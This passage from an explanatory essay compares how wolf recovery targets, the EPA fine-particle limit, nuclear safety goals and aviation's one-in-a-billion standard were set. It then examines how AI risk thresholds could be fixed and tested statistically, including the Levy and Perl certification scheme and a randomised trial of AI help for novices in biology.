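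Carroll and colleagues tried to explain the gap by testing how much each assumption changed the result. About half of the gap came from uncertainty about the biology, and the other half came from policy choices and factors that mixed biology with policy. The two plans differed on how much extinction risk was acceptable, what recovery means, and how cautious to be when the data were uncertain. Several members of Carroll's team had served on one or both of the recovery teams, so they were partly judging their own work, but they also had an unusually close view of how each target came about.

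They found that much of the drop in the target, from 750 in 2013 to 320 in 2017, reflects honest uncertainty about wolves, so the states did not simply invent a lower number. But better science does not explain the whole drop. A rancher or a conservationist who saw only the two targets could not tell how much of the change came from new biology and how much from a greater willingness to risk losing the wolf. Carroll and colleagues want agencies to show which parts of a target are policy, and to stop using viability analysis to make a politically acceptable number look scientific.

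### Wisconsin's thresholds

Sometimes a government states its threshold openly. Wisconsin adopted a population goal of 350 wolves in 1999, and a wolf population of 250 or fewer qualifies for the state's own list of threatened and endangered species. Treves and Louchouarn, in *Uncertainty and precaution in hunting wolves twice in a year*, accept both numbers as value judgements society has already made, and ask how likely a hunt is to push the population below them.

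In February 2021, soon after wolves lost federal protection, hunters in Wisconsin killed 218 wolves in less than three days, 99 more than the quota allowed. Because the state was considering a second hunt that November, Treves and Louchouarn estimated how many wolves there would be in April 2022. They started with the number in April 2021, added the pups likely to survive, and subtracted the deaths expected in an ordinary year and the wolves that hunters might kill. The inputs were uncertain, so they calculated a range of possible populations. They found a 13% chance that the population would fall below 350 even if hunters killed none.

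The paper declares that Adrian Treves holds unpaid positions with several groups that campaign for wolves. Its model is simple enough for a critic to rerun with other figures, which partly addresses the worry about bias. However, the paper also advises that a death toll of zero would be the precautionary choice, and the threshold of 350 wolves does not establish that, because it doesn't specify how small the chance of falling below it has to be. One official might find a 13% chance alarming while another tolerates 20%. A government that sets a threshold therefore still has to decide how sure it wants to be of staying above it.

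### The fight over delisting

Almost nobody disputes that wolves in the Great Lakes region have met the old federal target, which required Michigan and Wisconsin to have a combined 100 wolves while Minnesota's population stayed stable or grew. Michigan and Wisconsin now have about 19 times that number. The public radio report *Trump plan would allow ranchers to kill wolves* (KBIA, 2026) puts Michigan's population at more than 750 and Minnesota's at nearly 2,500. *Trump Put Wolf Protections on the Clock. What Would Change in Wisconsin?* (PJ Media, 2026) gives Wisconsin's 2026 estimate as about 1,162.

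But wolves there are still on the federal list. The first Trump administration delisted them in 2020, and a federal judge reversed the decision in February 2022. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Service Announces Gray Wolf Finding and National Recovery Plan* (2024), courts had by then struck down five of the agency's six final rules on wolves' status. One reason was that the agency had not considered how delisting wolves in one region would affect wolves nationwide. It promised a national recovery plan by December 2025 to deal with this problem.

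The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service dropped its gray wolf recovery plan a month before the deadline. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service Reverses Recovery Plan For Gray Wolves* quotes the agency's explanation that listed wolves were "no longer in need of conservation under the Act due to recovery". The Center for Biological Diversity, a conservation group, sued in February 2026. Knappenberger's *Feds face lawsuit over reversal on wolf recovery plan* reports the complaint's figures of fewer than 8,000 wolves on less than 15% of their historical range. The two sides roughly agree on how many wolves there are, but disagree mainly about how much of the country wolves must return to before they count as recovered.

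They also disagree about what the states would do. The agency can properly consider this question because the Act lists inadequate regulation among the grounds for protecting a species. Regan Downey of the Wolf Conservation Center told KBIA that the states lack the rules to prevent a sudden fall in numbers, and Wisconsin's 2021 hunt supports her claim. Wisconsin replies that it has since shortened the time hunters have to register a kill and tied each licence to one zone. In August 2025 a federal judge in Montana faulted the agency on similar points in the western states. Public Domain's *Denial Of Gray Wolf Protections Violated Endangered Species Act, Judge Rules* reports that the judge doubted the states' wolf counts, found that the agency had not examined poaching enough, and told it to consider historical range where no wolves now live.

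On 4 September 2026 President Trump ordered the Interior Department to determine by 3 December whether grey wolves and Mexican wolves meet the criteria for removing or reducing their protection. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the order as help for ranchers and describes the department's task as determining whether wolves qualify and beginning to delist or downlist them. Ranchers' incomes are a legitimate public concern, but under the Act they are not a reason for finding that a species has recovered. A delisting rule that follows from this order will have to be based on biology to survive in court.

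Congress does not face the same restriction, because it can change the law. It removed wolves in most of the Northern Rockies from the list in 2011, and in December 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill to end protection elsewhere. Lauren Boebert, the Republican who wrote the bill, said that "the science has been clear for years" and that wolves have fully recovered. She needed the science less than the agency does, because an elected legislature may decide that 6,000 wolves are enough, and voters can hold its members responsible for the choice.

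### Who pays for the wolves

Ranchers bear most of the direct cost of wolf recovery. According to KBIA, Minnesota confirmed 102 killings of livestock and pets by wolves in 2025, and by late October 2026 Wisconsin had confirmed 60 for the year and Michigan three. Losing a calf costs a farm hundreds to thousands of dollars. Some states compensate owners, but only for confirmed kills. Because a pack can eat a whole calf, bones included, and leave no evidence, actual losses are probably higher than the official count, though nobody knows by how much.

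These numbers are tiny compared with the national herd. *Trump Targets Big Bad Wolves* (Bolster and Aldhous, 2026) reports that wolves kill few cattle and that the removal of tariffs on foreign beef is hurting ranchers' incomes. But the losses fall unevenly. Most ranchers lose no animals to wolves, and a low average across the industry is little help to those who do. *Feds Scrap Nationwide Wolf Recovery Plan* (Peterson) reports that a single pack in California made 70 attacks on livestock in less than six months of 2025.

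The benefits are spread over far more people. Wolves eat deer and elk, which lets overgrazed plants recover, and many Americans who will never see a wolf are glad the country has them. Most of these people pay nothing for the wolves beyond their taxes. Biologists cannot determine by counting wolves whether it is fair to leave the costs to a few ranchers, because that is a question for theories of fair risk-bearing.

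Delisting might not help ranchers much. Treves told KBIA that his research had found heavier losses on neighbouring farms after people killed wolves on one farm, and that non-lethal methods worked best. Jonathan Miller, a Michigan farmer who supports delisting, has lost few animals since he put up an electric fence. Many farms cannot afford fences, so a government could help ranchers by paying for them, whether or not it delists wolves.

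### The case for keeping costs out

Supporters of the rule have a good reason for making officials decide "solely" on the data, even though this may seem dishonest if a finding of recovery always contains a value judgement. Ranchers, loggers and developers know what a protected species costs them and can put pressure on an agency, while the people who benefit from protection are scattered. If officials could weigh costs species by species, the strongest local interest would often win. What happened to the Mexican wolf's first target suggests that this fear is realistic, because local interests prevailed even with the rule in force.

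On this view, Congress has already made the value judgement, and officials only have to apply it. The US Supreme Court took a similar position in 1978, when it blocked the completion of a Tennessee dam that threatened the snail darter, a small fish. The court held that Congress had plainly chosen to give endangered species the highest priority, a policy it called "institutionalized caution".

The weakness in this argument is that Congress set a priority without specifying how much risk counts as danger. Officials still have to decide that, and a rule that forbids them to consider anything except data gives them a reason to present their decision as a scientific finding. Critics who object to the level of risk then have to attack the biology instead. This may be partly why wolf policy has been in court for more than 20 years.

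A better arrangement would keep costs out of decisions about individual species but set one standard for all of them. Congress, or the agency after public consultation, could fix an acceptable chance of extinction, the period it covers and the meaning of "range". They could consider costs at that stage, as Wilhere wants, when no single industry would know which species it was arguing about. Biologists would then apply the standard to each species using only the data. The standard would sometimes give a bad result, because species differ in how much people value them and how much they cost to save. But an official who wanted an exception would have to ask for one openly.

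### How far the comparison with AI goes

"Endangered" depends on a judgement about acceptable risk, as "safe" does in Lowrance's definition. A company that calls its model safe without saying how much risk it accepts is like an agency that calls wolves recovered without saying what chance of extinction it accepts. The Mexican wolf's two targets are also a warning to AI developers that a threshold can fall by more than half after powerful people object to it, and that the analysis behind the new one can still look rigorous.

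AI is harder to judge because it has no single outcome equivalent to extinction. Ranchers and conservationists disagree about wolves, but they agree on what it would mean for wolves to die out, and they can express that risk as one probability. An AI system can contribute to fraud, cyberattacks, biological weapons or a loss of human control. Someone has to choose a limit for each harm and a baseline to measure it against, and the harms can't be added up because they have no common unit.

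AI also has no population to count. Wolf counts are imperfect, and Wisconsin's newer method gives higher figures than its older one, but both count the same animals. Evaluators can count how many test tasks an AI model completes, but that number is only indirectly related to how many people the model will harm. Officials also have warning when a wolf population shrinks. Wisconsin's would have to fall below 350 and then 250 before it reached zero, and officials could ban hunting in the meantime. A new AI model may have abilities that the previous version lacked, so it may already have crossed a threshold by the time anyone tests it.

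Delisting a species is also easier to undo than releasing some AI models. Federal law requires five years of monitoring after a species leaves the list, and the agency can restore protection in an emergency. A company can likewise monitor a model after release and withdraw it if it does more harm than expected, but only if the company has kept the weights closed.

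## How do pollution, nuclear and aviation regulators set a limit?

As with the endangered species list, officials are not allowed to consider cost when they set American air quality standards. But the EPA has to publish a number for each pollutant, so anyone can see when its judgement changes. In 2024 the EPA cut its limit for fine particles, often called soot, by a quarter, and the states and industries that object have taken their case to the Supreme Court.

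### From health studies to a standard

Under the Clean Air Act, the Administrator of the EPA sets national limits for common air pollutants. Each limit must be "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". The Administrator's "judgment" determines how much illness is compatible with protecting public health and how wide a margin is adequate, because the Act defines neither.

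*Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court, describes how the EPA sets a limit on a pollutant. EPA staff first review the research and write an assessment of the pollutant's effects at different concentrations. A committee of independent experts reviews the existing limit and recommends any changes. The EPA Administrator then proposes a limit, takes public comments and makes the final decision. An Administrator who departs from the committee's advice in any important respect must explain why. The EPA must repeat this process at least every five years. The process roughly follows the Red Book's division between assessing a risk and managing it.

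Businesses and several states sued after the EPA revised its limits for ozone and particles in 1997. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations, Inc.* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the EPA Administrator may not consider the cost of meeting a limit when setting it. Justice Antonin Scalia described setting a limit as finding the highest concentration that public health can tolerate, then lowering it to leave a margin of safety.

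The challengers had argued that a very strict limit could damage health by closing whole industries and impoverishing their workers. Scalia accepted that this could happen but found that Congress had dealt with it elsewhere in the Act, for example by letting the EPA waive some deadlines. Officials therefore consider costs later, when they decide how and when polluters must comply.

The challengers also claimed that such a vague instruction unconstitutionally handed Congress's power to an agency. The Court disagreed, holding that a law need not specify "how much of the regulated harm is too much". An unelected official may make that value judgement, as long as Congress has given some guidance.

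### A pollutant with no harmless dose

Scalia's procedure suits a pollutant that is harmless below a certain concentration. Scientists can look for that concentration, and the Administrator only has to choose how far below it to set the limit. But the Supreme Court described ozone and particles as "nonthreshold" pollutants, which do some harm at any concentration above zero.

Suppose each microgram of fine particles per cubic metre of a city's air causes b extra deaths a year. Lowering the concentration from 12 to 11 would then prevent b deaths a year, and so would lowering it from 5 to 4. A graph of deaths against concentration would be a straight line down to zero, so no concentration above zero would be safe. An economist might stop cutting when removing the next microgram would cost more than the b lives saved were worth, but *Whitman* forbids the Administrator to weigh cost against lives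 in this way.

A limit of zero on fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across, would be the most protective, but nobody could meet it because they come from dust, farms, engines and factories as well as from fires. The Office of the Kentucky Attorney General's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, which asks the Supreme Court to hear the states' case against the 2024 limit, cites the EPA's finding that 44% of them come from wildland fires. The EPA Administrator has to choose a number above zero, and scientists can only estimate how much harm each number would allow.

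### From 12 micrograms to 9

In December 2020, during Donald Trump's first term, the Administrator of the US Environmental Protection Agency kept the annual limit for fine particles at 12 micrograms per cubic metre. In March 2024, Joe Biden's Administrator lowered it to 9. Both relied heavily on studies that compare rates of illness and death with the concentration of particles in the air. Each study reports the mean concentration in the places it covered.

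The 2020 Administrator averaged these means across a group of American studies and got 13.5. He took this as support for keeping the existing limit, which was lower. The 2024 Administrator instead used the lowest mean in any of the key American studies, 9.3, and set the limit slightly below it.

The evidence had also changed. Newer studies did more to rule out other causes of illness, and the figure of 9.3 came from one of these studies. The EPA's advisers had split over the limit in 2020, but in the later review they all agreed that 12 was too high. Most of them were new to the committee. Of the two who had served both times, one had previously supported 12 and now found it inadequate. The committee still disagreed about the right number, with a majority recommending 8 to 10 and a minority saying 10 to 11 would be enough.

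Industry groups argued that the EPA's own reasoning supported a limit of 10. A region has to meet the limit even where its air is dirtiest, so most people there breathe cleaner air than the limit allows. The EPA had calculated that a limit 15–18% above the mean pollution levels in the studies would generally keep people's exposure below the levels with the strongest evidence of harm.

| Way of reading the studies | Resulting figure (micrograms per cubic metre) | Limit it was used to support |
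|---|---|---|
| Average of the study means | 13.5 | 12 |
| Lowest study mean plus 15–18% | 10.7 to 11.0 | 10 |
| Lowest study mean, applied to the dirtiest places | 9.3 | 9 |

The Administrator chose 9 to protect people who live where the air is worst. The difference between the last two rows therefore depends largely on whether a limit should protect most residents or the most exposed ones, which studies of particles cannot settle.

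Setting the limit just below the lowest study mean also makes it depend on which places researchers happen to have studied. If particles have no harmless dose, a large enough study of cleaner towns would probably find harm there too, and the same method would then produce a lower limit.

The D.C. Circuit unanimously upheld the limit on 26 June 2026, but said that 9 was not necessarily "the only permissible judgment" on the evidence. The EPA, under Trump again, had asked the court to strike down its own rule instead of going through the public procedure for replacing it (Vargas, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*). It argued that the scientific review had been too narrow and that the previous Administrator should have considered costs, which it put at "hundreds of millions, if not billions of dollars" (AP, 2026). Under Biden, the EPA had estimated that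 the limit would prevent 4,500 premature deaths and more than 800,000 cases of asthma symptoms.

The limit is still the law, but the EPA has not yet designated the areas that fail to meet it. In July a federal judge in California ordered the agency to do so by 6 February 2027, and the agency is appealing (Lotshaw, 2026, *EPA Appeals Order To Determine Soot Standard Compliance*). In August industry groups asked the Supreme Court to review the D.C. Circuit's decision (Chemnick, 2026, *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards*). A coalition of 25 states made the same request in September.

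In their petition, the states are fairly open that setting a limit involves a value judgement. They argue that as a limit falls, the evidence of harm becomes less certain and compliance costs more, and that balancing the two is "a line-drawing decision that cannot be made lightly". They want the EPA to consider costs when it decides whether to revise a limit early. The D.C. Circuit replied that this would indirectly make costs a factor in setting the standard.

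### Policy presented as science

In *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation*, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner (1995) argued that agencies often exaggerate how much science contributes to their limits on toxic substances, so that they can avoid accountability for the policy choices behind those limits. In her account, when the evidence doesn't settle what the limit should be, someone at the agency has to choose, and the agency then presents the number as if the evidence had produced it.

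In *The Reverse Science Charade*, James Conrad (2003), a lawyer for the American Chemistry Council, a trade association for chemical companies, later called Wagner's thesis "fundamentally correct in many cases". Chemical companies benefit when people doubt an agency's science, so Conrad is not a neutral witness. But Wagner's argument doesn't favour weak limits, because an agency that admitted to making a policy choice could just as well choose a stricter number.

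*Shifting Sands* (Coglianese and Marchant, 2004) makes a related criticism of the EPA's 1997 limits for ozone and particles. The EPA said science required these limits to protect public health, yet it expected hundreds or even thousands of people to die each year from pollution that the limits allowed. The limits may have been reasonable, but the agency needed a principle to explain why it had not set them higher or lower. Coglianese and Marchant found that it kept changing its reasons instead.

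In *American Trucking Associations, Inc. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, the appeals court decision that led to *Whitman*, most of the panel found that the EPA had no intelligible principle for choosing its limits. Judge David Tatel dissented, pointing out that the agency had followed a disciplined process. For instance, it had used guidelines from the American Thoracic Society, a body of lung specialists, to decide which health effects were serious enough to count. This is a good answer to the charge that the Administrator could pick any number, but a weaker one to Coglianese and Marchant, because deciding which illnesses count does not settle how many cases are too many.

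Agencies have understandable reasons for presenting their choices as science. An official who says the evidence requires a limit of 9 attracts less blame than one who says 9 seemed a fair compromise. An agency is also safer in court if it can describe a disputed decision as scientific, because the Supreme Court said in a 1983 case about nuclear waste that judges should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. The ban on considering costs gives agencies another reason, as it does in decisions about endangered species.

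The 2026 ruling suggests that agencies could be more candid about their value judgements than they are. The D.C. Circuit deferred to the Administrator's scientific judgements, but it accepted that setting a limit "necessarily requires the exercise of policy judgment", and it upheld his special concern for people in the most polluted places. An agency can evidently admit to some value judgements and still win in court, as long as they concern health and not money.

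### The Benzene decision

Justice Stephen Breyer agreed with the result in *Whitman* and suggested that the Administrator could decide how much protection is enough by considering the risks that people ordinarily tolerate. The Supreme Court had reasoned similarly in a 1980 case about benzene, a chemical in petrol that causes leukaemia.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, lowered the limit for benzene in the air from 10 parts per million to 1. It assumed that no dose of a carcinogen was safe and chose the lowest level it thought industry could achieve. The Supreme Court struck down the new limit. In the leading opinion, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a safe workplace need not be free of all risk, since people don't call driving or breathing city air unsafe. OSHA had to show that the existing limit left workers with a significant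 risk before tightening it.

Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly could not be a significant risk, but that a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant if regularly inhaling petrol vapour had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal. He left OSHA to choose a point between these odds and acknowledged that the choice would rest largely on policy.

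These odds differ by a factor of a million, but the first is for a single drink and the second is for a habit. Someone who has five drinks of water a day for 70 years has about 128,000 of them. At one in a billion each, the lifetime risk is about 1 in 7,800, or about an eighth of the risk from the vapour. Whether a risk looks trivial can depend on whether people count it per drink or per lifetime.

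Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenting justices, objected that OSHA often could not calculate the odds, and that workers would bear the consequences while it waited for better data. OSHA issued the same limit of 1 part per million seven years later, in 1987, after estimating the risk and finding it significant. Since then it has generally used a judge's illustration as its working standard, treating a one-in-1,000 chance of death over a working lifetime as clearly significant.

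### Nuclear power and the risks of ordinary life

British and American nuclear regulators also started from risks that people already run, but turned them into explicit numbers. Koessler and colleagues report that in Britain, the risk of death to a member of the public from a nuclear plant is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 a year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between those levels, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

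The Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, proposed these figures in 1988. A public inquiry into a planned reactor at Sizewell in Suffolk had recommended that it publish guidelines on tolerable risk for public discussion. The regulator reasoned that workers in the most dangerous ordinary industries faced about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being killed each year. It thought the limit for the public should be ten times stricter, which was close to the average person's chance of dying in a road accident at the time. A risk of 1 in a million was small enough that most people would take no precautions against it. Officials chose the numbers, but the regulator invited public comments on them before publishing a revised version in 1992.

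Reasonable practicability is older than the numerical limits. In a 1949 case about the death of a coal miner, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave a risk alone only if the money, time and trouble needed to avert it would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan describe how this works for nuclear plants today. The operator submits a safety case that lists the hazards and explains why any further reduction would cost too much for what it would achieve, and the regulator judges each plant individually.

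Suppose a new valve would cost £3 million and prevent an expected 0.5 deaths over the life of a plant. If officials value preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £1 million, and an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the valve. Under ALARP the operator may still have to fit it, because a cost three times the benefit might not count as grossly disproportionate. The law does not fix the ratio, and regulators generally expect a higher one when the risk is close to the upper limit, so ALARP requires a large value judgement for each plant. But it also keeps operators looking for improvements after they have met the numerical limit.

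The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began work on its safety goals after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. It held workshops, published a draft for comment and tried the goals out before adopting them in 1986. One goal is that an average person's risk of prompt death from an accident at a nearby reactor should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of dying in all other accidents. About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, so the limit comes to about 1 in 2 million a year. A similar goal limits the risk of fatal cancer from plant operation to 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

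The Commission argued that such a small addition would not be significant to anyone living nearby. This is plausible for one industry, but if a thousand industries each added the same 0.1%, together they would double accidental deaths. A comparison with everyday dangers also leaves out whether people chose those dangers or gained anything from them.

Engineers cannot easily measure deaths near a plant that has never had a serious accident, so the Commission also uses figures for the reactor itself. Behrens and Özcan give these as a chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year and of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million. They call these figures requirements, but the Commission adopted its safety goals to guide its own regulations, not as conditions each plant must prove it meets. They also report that France's threshold for reactor failure is ten times stricter.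 French and American engineers know much the same physics, so the difference probably reflects how cautious each regulator wants to be.

### One in a billion

Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for a catastrophic failure came from accident records. Regulators' guidance explains the arithmetic. In the past, airliners had a serious accident about once in every million hours of flight, and failures in the aircraft's own systems caused about one in ten of these. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, which allowed one such accident in ten million hours. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a catastrophe, and divided the allowance equally among them:

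(1/1,000,000) × (1/10) × (1/100) = 1/1,000,000,000.

The guidance calls the figure of 100 arbitrary. The decision to do no worse than the past was a value judgement, and a cautious regulator could have asked for a tenfold improvement. Because the limit is set per flight hour, it allows more accidents as people fly more. If the world's airliners flew 50 million hours a year, one accident in ten million hours would mean five accidents a year.

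Engineers at aviation authorities and manufacturers worked out this approach, first in Britain in the 1960s and later in the United States, where the Federal Aviation Administration put the figure into technical guidance. The regulation required only that such a failure be "extremely improbable". Passengers had much less say in this number than people near Sizewell had in theirs, and few have complained, perhaps because flying became so safe. Passengers also benefit from the flight that puts them at risk, which is not true of everyone who lives near a reactor.

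A strict numerical limit does not help if engineers misjudge which failures it should cover. Before the Boeing 737 MAX entered service, Boeing judged that a fault in its new flight-control software would not be catastrophic, because it expected pilots to correct the problem within seconds. The software therefore did not have to meet the one-in-a-billion standard. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Investigators linked both crashes to the software, and regulators around the world grounded the aircraft.

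### What AI lacks

AI developers have no comparable record of failures. Airliners had flown for decades before regulators calculated the one-in-a-billion limit. Such a record also lets people check a limit after it has been set. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At a rate of one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years, there should have been about two, but at least five reactors have melted down: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. The comparison is rough, since the reactors had different designs and a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. Even so, it gives critics reason to ask whether the engineers' estimates were too optimistic.

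The Hugging Face attack is one serious failure, which is not enough to calculate a rate. Companies also replace their models every few months, so any record soon goes out of date. Many harms never enter a record. A plane crash is hard to miss, whereas someone who loses money to a convincing email may never learn that an AI system wrote it.

AI also has no settled unit of exposure. Aviation regulators count flight-hours, nuclear regulators count reactor-years, and the EPA measures air pollution in micrograms per cubic metre. An AI developer could count questions, tasks, users or hours of operation, and the choice can change which system looks safer. The table compares two invented systems that each cause ten serious harms a year.

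| | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Work done in a year | 10 billion answers of one minute each | 1 million jobs of 24 hours each |
| Serious harms in a year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of harm per task | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| Chance of harm per hour | 1 in 17 million | 1 in 2.4 million |

The chatbot looks 10,000 times safer per task but only about seven times safer per hour, and over a year the two do equal harm. Even with an agreed unit, the number of people exposed per unit would vary. An hour's flight endangers mainly the people on board, but an hour of an agent's work might affect one user or everyone whose data is on a server the agent can reach.

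## What part of an AI threshold can be settled by testing?

AI developers lack the accident records that aviation regulators used, but they can run a system many times before release and count its failures. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a way to turn these tests into a safety certificate. An authority decides how often a system may fail before anyone measures how often it does.

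### A limit from an authority, a measurement from a test

In stage one, the authority sets the acceptable failure rate, δ, which is the highest failure rate a system may have and still pass. It also sets ε, the range of inputs the limit covers. For example, ε might specify how much glare or dirt on the lens a car's camera system has to cope with, or which misspellings and changes of wording a chatbot has to handle.

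Levy and Perl say that engineering alone cannot determine either of these. They compare δ to a speed limit, which a society sets knowing that some people will still die on the roads.

In stage two, a tester runs the system on a sample of inputs from the agreed range and calculates an upper bound, a figure that the true failure rate is very unlikely to exceed. The system passes if the bound is no higher than δ. Since the tester does not need to see inside the system, someone who distrusts the developer can repeat the test. After any material change, the system has to pass again.

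The authority publishes δ before anyone sees a result, so the scheme has the advantage that Koessler and colleagues attribute to setting a limit in advance. It would also give a number to the EU AI Act's requirement that residual risk be "judged to be acceptable".

### How the test produces a bound

Two existing statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, do the measuring. Suppose a car's camera has correctly recognised a pedestrian in a photograph. RoMA makes many altered copies of the photograph, adding random noise or glare within the limits of ε, and runs the network on each one. The network gives every possible label a confidence score. For each copy, RoMA records the highest score given to any wrong label, because the camera fails when a wrong label scores highest overall.

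RoMA then tests whether these scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. If they do not, it transforms them mathematically and tests again. Once the scores fit the curve, it can calculate the chance of failure from their average and spread, even if no copy has failed. Suppose the wrong-label scores average 0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.07, and the camera fails when a wrong label reaches 0.5. That threshold is six standard deviations above the average, and on a normal curve the chance of a score that high is about one in a billion.

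gRoMA repeats the procedure for a random set of pedestrian photographs and averages the results. It then adds a margin in case the sample was unrepresentative, which gives the upper bound.

The figure of one in a billion depends heavily on the assumption that scores follow the normal bell curve. A thousand copies will include very few scores more than three standard deviations above the average, so nobody has observed the part of the curve that the figure describes. The logistic distribution is also bell-shaped, and so similar that a hundred scores are often too few to tell the two apart. If scores follow a logistic distribution with the same average and spread, the chance of failure is 1 in 53,000, about 19,000 times as high. Toxicologists had the same problem with dimethylnitrosamine, because the choice of mathematical model mattered most at doses too low to test.

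Levy and other colleagues had earlier checked RoMA against exact counts, which are feasible only for small networks. On networks of 300 neurons that help aircraft avoid collisions, its estimates were within 1% of the exact answer. RoMA did less well with large language models. When the researchers added random typing errors to the text, the scores often failed the bell-curve test even after rescaling. The estimates were still close, at 94.44% in one case against a true figure of 94.61%. But that error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times one in a billion, so estimates this accurate are of little use for checking a limit that strict.

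If the scores do not fit the curve, the tester can either count every possible case, which soon becomes impractical, or narrow ε to a range where the scores do fit. But the authority chose ε to describe the conditions users will meet, and narrowing it risks changing it to suit the statistics instead. Levy and Perl want the certificate to flag whatever it leaves out.

Their worked example is an automatic emergency brake. They set δ at one in a billion per hour of operation and divide it among glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, weighting each by how often a car would encounter it. They call the example a proof of concept. It contains no failure counts from a real brake, and they say full validation would require a deployed system.

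The example's units are also easy to confuse, because δ is a rate per hour while RoMA estimates failures per altered image. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 108,000 an hour. If one misread picture could cause a crash, the camera could misread no more than about one picture in 100 trillion. If a crash required ten misread pictures in a row, and each misreading were independent of the last, a rate of almost 4% would be good enough. But the misreadings would not be independent, because low sun that blinds the camera in one picture will probably blind it in the next. Converting between the rates therefore requires a model of how the car behaves on the road, which the image tests do not provide.

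### How many trials a limit requires

A tester who does not want to rely on the bell curve can simply count failures. Suppose a system fails with probability δ on each trial, and the trials are independent. Its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − δ)ⁿ. For a clean run to count as evidence at the 99% confidence level, that chance must be no more than 1%:

(1 − δ)ⁿ ≤ 0.01, which gives n ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(1 − δ) ≈ 4.6/δ.

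A limit of one failure in a thousand requires about 4,600 trials without a failure, and a limit of one in a billion requires 4.6 billion. A single failure raises the first figure to about 6,600.

gRoMA needs far more because it takes its margin from Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent trials, this says that the measured average will fall short of the true one by t or more with a probability of at most e^(−2nt²). Setting that probability to 1% gives

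n = ln(100) / (2t²) ≈ 2.3/t².

For a margin of one in a billion, n is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. The required n is this large because the inequality does not use the fact that failures are rare. It holds for any failure rate, including rates near one half, where results vary most by chance.

| Limit or margin | Trials needed if none fails | Trials needed with Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 460 | 23,000 |
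| 1 in 1,000 | 4,600 | 2.3 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 4.6 million | 2.3 trillion |
| 1 in 1 billion | 4.6 billion | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |

A computer running a thousand trials a second would finish 4.6 billion trials in 53 days. It would take about 73 million years to run the number of trials in the bottom right-hand corner, and even then the system would pass only if its measured failure rate were practically zero.

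Levy and Perl accept that Hoeffding's inequality is very conservative and could deny a certificate to a system that is safe enough. Simple counting has the same fault in a milder form. A system that fails once in 2,000 trials fails half as often as a limit of one in 1,000 allows, but it has a 90% chance of failing at least once in 4,600 trials. Its developer could still show that it meets the limit by running a longer test.

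"99% confidence" means that a system over the limit has at most a 1% chance of passing, not that a certified system has a 99% chance of meeting the limit. Suppose companies submit 1,000 systems to the test of 4,600 trials. Of these systems, 900 are just over the limit and the other 100 fail half as often as the limit allows. About nine of the 900 and ten of the 100 would pass, so nearly half of the certified systems would be just over the limit. To know how far to trust a certificate, an official also needs some idea of how good the submitted systems were.

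All of this assumes the trials resemble real use. Random sampling can miss a narrow set of inputs on which a system fails badly, and criminals will look for those inputs. RoMA treats failures as accidents, as aircraft engineers do, and Levy and Perl do not claim that it measures resistance to attack. They also cite evidence that leading language models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests in 5–20% of cases after trivial changes to wording or format. Their scheme therefore suits a brake much better than a general-purpose model.

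### Novices in a laboratory

Evaluators of general-purpose models often measure what a model enables people to do, or what it can do alone, rather than how often it fails. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that could be misused.

The study's 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance on five tasks that together model how a scientist builds a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they produced was harmless. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the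 results did not know which participants had used AI.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% in the other group, and a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. In an unplanned analysis of all the tasks together, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the chance of success, to 2.62.

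The trial found no significant difference with AI, but this does not show that AI made no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

Suppose an authority had ruled that a model may not more than double a novice's success at such tasks. The best estimate, 1.4, is within that limit, but the upper bound of the range, 2.6, is over it. The models would therefore pass if an official required proof of harm to reject them, but not if the official required proof of safety to approve them. Levy and Perl's rule requires proof of safety, since it compares the upper bound with the limit.

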